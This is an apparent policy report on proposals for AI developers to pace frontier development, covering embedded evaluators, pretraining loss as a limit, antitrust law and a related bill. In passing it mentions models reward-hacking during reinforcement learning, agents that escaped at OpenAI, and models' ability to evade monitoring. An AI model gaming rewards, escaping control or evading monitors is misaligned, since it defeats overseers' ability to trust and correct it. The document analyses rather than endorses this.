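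Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention his pledge. If two companies can mean such different things by "embedded evaluators", a pacing agreement would have to define the term.

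Under any such agreement, the evidence that would convince competitors that a company is keeping to a limit may also help them catch up. METR ran into this problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators were free to publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An evaluator could avoid some of this problem by certifying only that a company is within the limit, provided that the other companies trust the evaluator.

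Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei drew a comparison with bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and banks cannot remove them.

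This objection is convincing if METR is supposed to stop Anthropic from doing something, but it matters less if METR's job is to tell others what is happening. If Anthropic expelled the team, its competitors would notice, and an agreement could treat the expulsion as a breach. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying them.

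### What an agreement needs

Rivals have agreed to limit a technology race before. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the total tonnage of their battleships. They first needed a shared measure, so they defined a ship's "standard displacement" as its weight when ready for sea, without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Britain and the United States were allowed 525,000 tons each, and Japan 315,000. Verification was weak because the treaty provided for no inspectors. Enforcement was also weak, because the other countries could do little about cheating except leave the treaty and start building again.

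The treaty held back battleship construction for more than a decade. It limited the size of cruisers, a smaller kind of warship, but not their number, so the navies competed by building cruisers instead. Some countries also built cruisers heavier than the limit and misreported their weight.

An agreement between AI developers would need the same four parts: a measure, a limit, verification and a response to cheating. If the companies are in a stag hunt, good verification might be enough, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need a real penalty.

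### Pretraining loss as the measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes the most developed proposal for a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22. He suggests pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each one it estimates the probability of every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text that the model has not seen before. Here are two imaginary models predicting the same three tokens:

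| | Model A's probability | Model A's loss | Model B's probability | Model B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Second token | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Third token | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Average | | 1.07 | | 0.74 |

Model B predicts better, so its loss is lower. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 2.9 for Model A and 2.1 for Model B. On average, Model A's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between 2.9 equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

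Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that most of the many techniques developers use only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and that surprising new abilities mainly appear when prediction improves. He adds that the measure works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research. He proposes "common limits" on loss, combined with other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

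OpenAI also published the loss of its own models, although this shows competitors where it stands. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures for 13 models at METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old pace but less than eight months at the new one, so companies that spent a year negotiating a limit might pass it before they reached an agreement.

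The acceleration may be less dramatic than it looks. With only 13 models, the recent slope depends on very few of them, and OpenAI concedes that it measured them on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as evidence that this stage of training still has room to improve.

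Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. He expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know which ones. Altman and Brockman did not give a number on November 30 either. They want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would let those limits rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, read OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a principle can come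 before a number, but no company can break the rule until there is a number.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons not to rely on this measure.

Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can improve a model enormously while hardly changing its loss. The figures below, for four OpenAI models, come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's reply. The scores are from an index of overall capability that Anthropic calculates.

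| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit could have been in force throughout that period without restraining OpenAI much, while its models learned to reason and to act as agents.

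Pachocki had acknowledged this gap, which is one reason he wanted other measurements alongside loss. The objection is also weaker now than it would have been in 2025, because pretraining has started to improve quickly again.

Kaplan's next objection is that loss is easy to game. A lower loss means a better model, so a company trying to stay within a limit would want its loss to look higher than its model's ability warrants. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the absurd example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. The first Z in the test would make its loss infinite, yet the model could still do almost anything that doesn't need a Z. An auditor would spot this immediately, but subtler tricks, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or a training goal other than predicting the next token,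 could be hard to tell from honest research. A company can also cheat on a capability index, but Kaplan expects it would have to give up more to do so.

The last objection resembles what happened with the cruisers. If an agreement limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. A model that learns from rewards can learn to get the reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, shares the worry about reinforcement learning but thinks Kaplan puts too much trust in the test scores he uses to support it.

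Kaplan considers loss a far better measure than the computing power used in training, but he would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed reporting how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what people fear than loss is, but harder to define. Anthropic had trouble wording its own threshold for automated research, which suggests that rival companies would not agree on a definition quickly.

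### Progress in storage

A limit on loss would also leave companies free to keep discovering better training methods without using them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among Anthropic's concerns, and Larsen and colleagues consider it one of the proposal's main weaknesses. If a limit holds for a year while a company's researchers find improvements that would have lowered loss by 0.15, the company can use all of them at once in its next training run after the limit ends. In the meantime, spies could steal the methods and pass them to someone outside the agreement.

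The stored progress gives each company a growing reason to cheat. A company that breaks the limit in the first month gains a month's lead at most. After a year, it could gain most of a year's lead before the others responded, so a penalty that was large enough to deter cheating at the beginning might now be too small.

Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, even in a simple form that forbids any lower loss for a few months. The delay gives safety researchers more time, and companies might lift the limit gradually or keep it permanently. Larsen and colleagues would prefer that it also restrict research into more efficient pretraining, but that would be much harder to verify, since an inspector can measure a trained model more easily than detect an idea in a researcher's notes.

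### Why the companies' numbers cannot be compared

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves, but nobody can tell from them whose models predict text better. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. OpenAI measured loss on its own unpublished computer code. Code is repetitive and follows strict rules, so a model would normally have a lower loss on it than on a novel.

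The units differ because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 18. If one company's system splits the paragraph into 20 tokens, its loss is 0.9 per token. If the other's splits it into 30, its loss is 0.6. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. A single limit on loss per token would therefore stop an Anthropic model before an equally good OpenAI model. This would give Anthropic a selfish reason to resist such a limit, although Kaplan's main evidence comes from OpenAI's models and does not depend on Anthropic's token counts.

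A fairly simple solution to this problem is to test every model on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters, which does not depend on how a model splits the text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a suitable collection of text without much difficulty. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a company that trained on it would get a misleading result. It would also need to test models that the companies have not released, which would require the same inside access that evaluators are only beginning to get.

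### Who sets the pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei proposed slowing the race when his own company, Anthropic, was winning it. The company was then preparing to sell its shares and telling people about a potential market of $30 trillion.

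Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its form. Suppose the leader's loss is 0.75 and a follower's is 0.80 on the same test. A fixed limit of 0.70 stops the leader first and gives the follower time to catch up. A speed limit of 0.05 a year keeps them 0.05 apart for as long as it lasts. Pachocki proposed fixed limits, to be passed one at a time, while Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of progress. Karpf's suspicion therefore applies more to Amodei's version. In Amodei's defense, he does not ask companies to settle the matter alone. He wrote in September that society must have a say in how AI is used, and in November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits.

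David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, had the opposite complaint. On September 12 he effectively dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He also stressed that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts that American companies cannot slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones.

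Anthropic has since partly met the challenge. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Unlike the summer's pauses, this delay did not follow a particular security incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

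The waiting period gives Anthropic time to look for faults in a model before the model affects its successors, but it will not slow the company much. If Anthropic built a new frontier model every three months and could do nothing useful while it waited, the rule would lengthen each cycle by about 15%. The delay is probably shorter than that, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model. The six-week postponement sets the company back more, but neither step requires OpenAI or Google to do anything.

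OpenAI's publication of its loss figures was also voluntary and gave its rivals useful information. Altman called it the most important thing the company had published in a while and hoped that the field would agree on common limits, but it had not done so by early December. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki had not named anyone to decide whether a company had crossed a limit. The evaluators now inside the companies have no power to stop a training run. The agreement could be partly self-enforcing if the companies promised to resume full speed as soon as one of them broke it. That threat deters a company only if it expects the others to discover the breach before its lead is too large for them to close.

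## Whether antitrust law lets rivals agree on safety

American antitrust law lets AI developers do a good deal of safety work together, but an agreement to slow down is hard to defend. A court could treat it as a promise among competitors to give customers a worse product, and could refuse to consider whether the public would be safer. Amodei recognized this problem when he proposed pacing, and wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google.

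### How a court decides

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A court has to answer three questions:

1. Did the companies agree? A company that slows down alone, for whatever reason, does not break Section 1. An agreement need not be in writing, and a shared understanding is enough.
2. Does the agreement restrain trade? In a literal sense almost any contract does, because a bakery that promises all its bread to one hotel can't sell it to another.
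3. Is the restraint unreasonable? Since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the statute as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

Courts answer the third question in two main ways. Some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without examining their effects or considering justifications. The Justice Department can also prosecute them as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years.

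Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well. Suppose three AI developers jointly pay for a laboratory to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they also tell one another their release dates. They could argue that none of them would have built such a good laboratory alone. A plaintiff might reply that the laboratory would have worked as well without sharing the dates.

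The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all bring antitrust cases. So can customers, who collect three times their loss if they win. A company that has satisfied one of them can still be sued by the others.

### Why a safety purpose may not be a defense

The main obstacle to a safety defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, hurried work and dangerous buildings.

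This was a race-to-the-bottom argument, much like the one AI developers now make. The Court did not decide whether it was true. It held that the rule of reason has no place for "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", and added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

AI developers could try to distinguish their case from that of the engineers, who had restricted talk about prices, which is close to price fixing. Developers could argue that customers want safe models but can't judge safety for themselves, so a common test would strengthen competition by letting them compare products. That argument is reasonable for a common test, but it works less well for a common limit on how fast models improve, because customers don't need all models to improve slowly to compare them.

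Another difficulty is that most of the people a slowdown would protect are not customers. Courts normally look at how an agreement affects buyers in the market concerned. If a slowdown protected a hospital patient's records from an attacker, a court might not count the patient's benefit at all, but it would count a subscriber's longer wait for a better chatbot as a harm. Antitrust law therefore tends to leave out the harm to outsiders that gives companies a reason to agree.

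The Justice Department has also treated an agreement to hold back a technology as illegal. In 1969 it sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust fumes. The companies settled without admitting it. Their alleged delay left the public breathing dirtier air, whereas AI developers want a delay to protect the public. A court that followed the engineers' case might not be able to give this difference much weight, even though most people would think it decisive.

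### Four kinds of cooperation

The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. The ratings below are rough because they are based on cases from other industries.

| Cooperation | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | One company warns others about accounts that are copying its model | Low, if they avoid prices, customers and product plans |
| Joint testing | Rivals pay one laboratory to test all their models | Fairly low, but the tests may reveal what each company is about to release |
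| Common standards | Every company agrees to pass the same test before release | Moderate, and higher if the standard shuts out smaller competitors |
| Agreeing to slow development | No company trains a more capable model for six months | High, and possibly illegal per se |

Company lawyers seem to be cautious even about the first row. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by Schnabel and Crane, gives distillation as an example. Their Law Reform Institute advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject. A Chinese developer that wants to copy American models can open accounts with several companies, each of which sees only its own part of the campaign. The companies could catch more of it by comparing network addresses, patterns of use and coded fingerprints of suspicious questions.

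Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helps them share safety information. Smaller developers and SpaceXAI are not members. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to spot distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". If the law is the real reason, this is surprising, because sharing warnings about fraudulent customers is among the easiest kinds of cooperation to defend.

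Standards are riskier because companies have often used them against competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire protection association and vote against approving plastic pipes. The Supreme Court refused in 1988 to give them immunity from an antitrust suit. An AI standard could shut out competitors by accident. If every new model had to pass tests costing $100 million, Google could easily pay, but a startup might have to close.

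A standard can also turn into a slowdown. Requiring developers to be able to monitor a model before releasing it delays only those that cannot yet do so, while banning everyone from training a better model before July delays even a developer with excellent safeguards. The first rule is easier to defend. Pachocki's proposal to lift each limit on pretraining loss once safety research reaches a milestone falls somewhere between the two.

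An agreement to slow down could raise antitrust problems even if officials would welcome the delay. An executive order in 2026 asked companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Suppose several companies would like to give it 90 days, but each is afraid of losing two months to the others. They could all agree to wait, but Schnabel and Crane think antitrust fears would probably stop them. They add that public safety arguments do poorly in court even under the rule of reason.

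### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California on September 18, 2026. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

The plaintiffs' single claim, under Section 1, is that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are limiting output and quality, as a cartel does. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, nor to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The Supreme Court has protected such joint lobbying since 1961, even when the companies want a law that would hurt their competitors.

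The plaintiffs allege what they call a quality-adjusted overcharge, meaning they pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have produced. Antitrust plaintiffs more often complain that a price went up. Suppose an agreement makes a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less. Each subscriber loses $1 a month, so ten million subscribers lose $120 million a year. A court would triple that to $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one of the defendants. They also want an injunction to stop the alleged agreement.

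Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal and the approving replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as the acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law. That inference seems a little unfair, since careful people ask about the law before acting, but Altman's refusal to wait strengthens it.

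The plaintiffs also allege that the companies cooperated in private. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), they claim that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. They also claim that on September 15, OpenAI's head of global policy confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks. That confirmation did not include SpaceXAI, so the case against Musk's company appears to rest mostly on his public approval of Amodei's essay.

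The plaintiffs' biggest problem is timing. They concede that the alleged agreement had not yet affected any product, because it was only days old and models take months to develop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released new models. To win damages, the plaintiffs would have to prove that these models would have been better without an agreement, and by how much. An injunction is easier to get because it requires only a threatened loss.

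The latest known information about the case comes from Levine's report, updated on October 3. By then, the plaintiffs had served all four companies with the complaint, and the companies had until October 14 or 15 to respond. The first case conference was scheduled for December 23. No judge had yet certified the class. Certification would allow the four subscribers to sue on behalf of the rest of the class.

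### When public statements become an agreement

Two Supreme Court cases support different answers. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to stop other cinemas from showing their films later at very low prices. Most largely did as he asked. The Court found an agreement among the distributors without proof that they had spoken to one another, because each knew that the plan needed the others and went along with it. The *Buist* plaintiffs can present Amodei's essay as a similar letter, addressed to the whole industry.

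In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had stayed out, and the head of one had told a newspaper that competing might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The Court ordered the case dismissed because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out. Plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behavior alone is not enough.

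More suggests an agreement in *Buist* than in *Twombly*, because the companies' leaders answered one another within hours and their employees were holding meetings. But the film distributors carried out the plan in the letter, while the AI executives mostly praised an idea without naming a speed or a date. The executives could have agreed that it should happen without agreeing to do it.

The working group may therefore matter more than the essay. If its members discussed tests and incident reporting, they were doing fairly ordinary safety work. Notes about when each company planned to train its next model would be much more damaging. Courts also ask whether a company's conduct would make sense if it were acting alone. OpenAI's pauses after its agents escaped meet that standard easily. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run looks independent too, since Anthropic did not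 make it conditional on its rivals' actions. If OpenAI and Google then postponed their own training by six weeks, a jury might find it harder to believe that they had acted independently.

A company in a stag hunt has good reason to promise to be careful as long as its rivals are, but to a plaintiff's lawyer that promise looks like an invitation to form a cartel. The company can reduce the legal risk by stating what it will do and asking for nothing in return, but its rivals then have less reason to follow.

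### Legal protection without a new exemption

Companies that want more certainty have several options under existing law. The table includes a new exemption for comparison.

| Option | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | A general statement of what federal enforcers will tolerate | Customers and states can still sue |
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | An answer about one particular plan | Often takes months, and customers and states can still sue |
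| Joint-research statute | Rule of reason, and no triple damages for ventures that notify the government | Does not cover limits on members' other research |
| Government-supervised agreement | A defense in antitrust suits | Needs a willing administration |
| New exemption | Protection from federal enforcers and private plaintiffs | Needs Congress to act |

Agency guidance worked fairly well for cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies were afraid to warn competitors about hackers, so they issued a statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock" to legitimate sharing. Companies still had enough doubts that Congress passed a statute 20 months later, in December 2015. For AI, the agencies have instead reduced their guidance. In late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and when Schnabel and Crane wrote,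 the agencies had issued nothing on AI security to replace them.

A company can get a more specific answer by describing its plan to the Justice Department and requesting a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Because these procedures take time, they would suit a plan for a permanent testing laboratory better than a response to a security flaw that a hostile government might exploit next week. Neither would have protected the companies from *Buist*, because private citizens brought that suit.

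A 1984 statute encourages joint research, and Congress later extended it to joint production and to organizations that write standards. Schnabel and Crane think it is of little use for AI security, because it favors formal ventures while researchers need to call one another quickly. It is even less useful for an agreement to slow AI development, because it generally leaves out agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a slowdown would. Its protection for standards covers the organization that writes them but not the companies that take part.

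The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows a fourth arrangement. The government can invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defense. Officials sponsor the agreement and supervise the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The companies then get a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of masks and other medical equipment. The procedure is fairly close to the mediation Amodei asked for. But the law is mainly a tool for increasing production, so a court might be reluctant to let it be used to hold production back.

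Hanley and Rao, who oppose an exemption, also want structured safety talks as a temporary measure until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. This suggests that even people who distrust the companies' motives can accept letting the companies meet under rules.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat sponsored it in the House. A summary from Senator Schiff's office presents the bill mainly as a response to Chinese distillation of American models, but its text covers much more.

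The bill lists six kinds of security risk:

- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
- serious help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- grave disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that the people responsible for it can no longer properly oversee or shut down;
- AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of these dangers likely;
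- vulnerability to intruders.

Companies could share information and help one another in good faith to deal with any of these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. The list includes loss of control and self-improvement, the dangers that led Amodei to propose pacing.

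Suppose three developers agreed not to train more capable models for six months because they could not monitor their newest ones. They could start as soon as they sent the notice, since the bill requires neither approval nor a waiting period. If subscribers then sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose". Under the bill's definition, any other purpose could play no more than an insubstantial part.

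That would be difficult to prove. A six-month pause in training could save each company a lot of money and spare it the fear of being overtaken. The *Buist* plaintiffs quote Amodei as writing that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei may have meant only that nobody should lose by being careful, but a jury could conclude that protecting profits was part of the plan. If the standard is this strict, the exemption might protect information sharing well but offer little protection for a real slowdown.

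The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the listed risks overall. Hostile use of AI by China is one of those risks, so an administration that thought a slowdown would let China catch up could use the bill against the companies it was meant to protect, if a judge agreed.

Schnabel and Crane believe that these safeguards make abuse very unlikely. The safeguards have two weak spots, however. First, the bill expressly says that its protection for information sharing does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but that sentence does not mention the protection for agreed delays. The requirement of an exclusive purpose should still exclude most such abuse. Second, the government would have to keep the notices secret, so customers might never learn that an agreement existed. Secrecy makes sense for a notice that describes a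 security hole, but it is harder to justify for a six-month halt in training by the three largest developers.

The idea has come up in other legislation too. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill at one stage earlier in the year. In the House, Bob Latta, one of the bill's sponsors, drafted similar wording as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which also covered coordinated delays. Both efforts began before Amodei's essay, so they were not simply a response to it.

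### Europe and Britain

An American exemption would not protect the companies abroad. The European Union's founding treaty specifically forbids agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be $6.8 billion for Anthropic at its recent pace.

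European law also contains a general exception that American law lacks. Companies may make an agreement that restricts competition if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and preserves enough competition. They have to judge for themselves whether they qualify. British law has nearly the same rule. In its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, the British competition authority counts the benefits of fighting climate change to all British consumers, not only to those who buy the product. If it treated AI safety the same way, it could count benefits to people who don't buy the product, which an American court would probably ignore.

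### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of a new law argue that uncertainty does harm even if the companies would win in court. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that the perception that enforcers might act can deter a cautious company from cooperating on safety, in an industry where competition already rewards cutting corners. A careful lawyer has little to lose by forbidding a call to a rival, and the company's researchers may not ask again.

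Most of the evidence for this comes from the companies, their lawyers or people who helped to shape the bill. Meserole's testimony is the most concrete because it describes a specific conversation that did not take place. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly worked together for weeks without an exemption, so fear of antitrust law apparently prevents some useful exchanges without stopping the companies from discussing safety altogether. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, hinted that companies may also use the legal risk as an excuse, saying that once they can coordinate without it, "they lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

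The companies have asked for more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" because it thinks the companies want protection from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. Hanley and Rao are also suspicious of the request.

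It is reasonable to suspect developers who ask for an antitrust exemption, because an industry that wanted to form a cartel would ask for one too. But limiting their own training would be an odd way for the leading developers to keep out newcomers, since a fixed limit gives followers time to catch up. Requiring expensive tests would work better. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by making any exemption narrow, public and temporary.

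Antitrust specialists mostly prefer a smaller step than an exemption. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked its panel of experts whether agreements to slow the rollout of AI need special protection, and published the replies in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to issue guidance or to answer requests for review letters promptly. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another noted that agencies can amend or withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can change a statute. A business lobby's panel might be expected to have some sympathy for a request from large companies, so its reluctance is fairly persuasive.

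The panel's preference has a weakness. One panelist cited the engineers' case as arguably forbidding agencies and courts to weigh safety against competition at all. If that is right, agencies can promise not to sue over an agreement to slow down, but they cannot make it legal. Guidance would then be enough for sharing warnings and running joint tests, which are probably lawful already, but a slowdown agreement would still need a statute. Another panelist rejected both approaches and wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to keep AI safe.

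A statutory exemption might also help companies enforce an agreement. Courts normally refuse to enforce contracts that violate antitrust law, so today a developer that broke its promise to slow down could argue that the promise was illegal. With an exemption, the other parties could probably sue it for damages, providing the outside penalty needed for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. But the Banks–Schiff bill only permits agreements, so a developer that would rather race does not have to join one.

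## Public rules that bind every developer

A law binds even developers that would refuse to join a voluntary agreement. It also removes the competitive disadvantage of being the only careful firm, because rivals have to take the same precautions.

Suppose two firms have finished equally good models, and each must decide whether to spend three months testing before release. If both release immediately, faults in the untested models put off some customers, so both firms earn less than if both had tested first. The table shows one firm's profit in millions of dollars, without a rule and with a $150 million fine for skipping the tests.

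| | No fine | $150 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | 300 | 300 |
| The firm releases while its rival waits | 400 | 250 |
| The firm waits while its rival releases | 100 | 100 |
| Both firms release | 200 | 50 |

Without the fine, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $100 million more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and earn only $200 million each. With the fine, releasing now earns a firm $50 million less, whatever its rival does, so both wait, earn $300 million each, and pay no fine. A firm that waited alone would still earn only $100 million, but it no longer has reason to expect its rival to release now.

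A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law against its own conduct. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that even if most companies behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

The fine also has to be large enough to deter a firm that might not be caught. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the expected cost of a $150 million fine is $75 million, less than the $100 million gain, and both firms go back to releasing early. The fine would then have to exceed $200 million.

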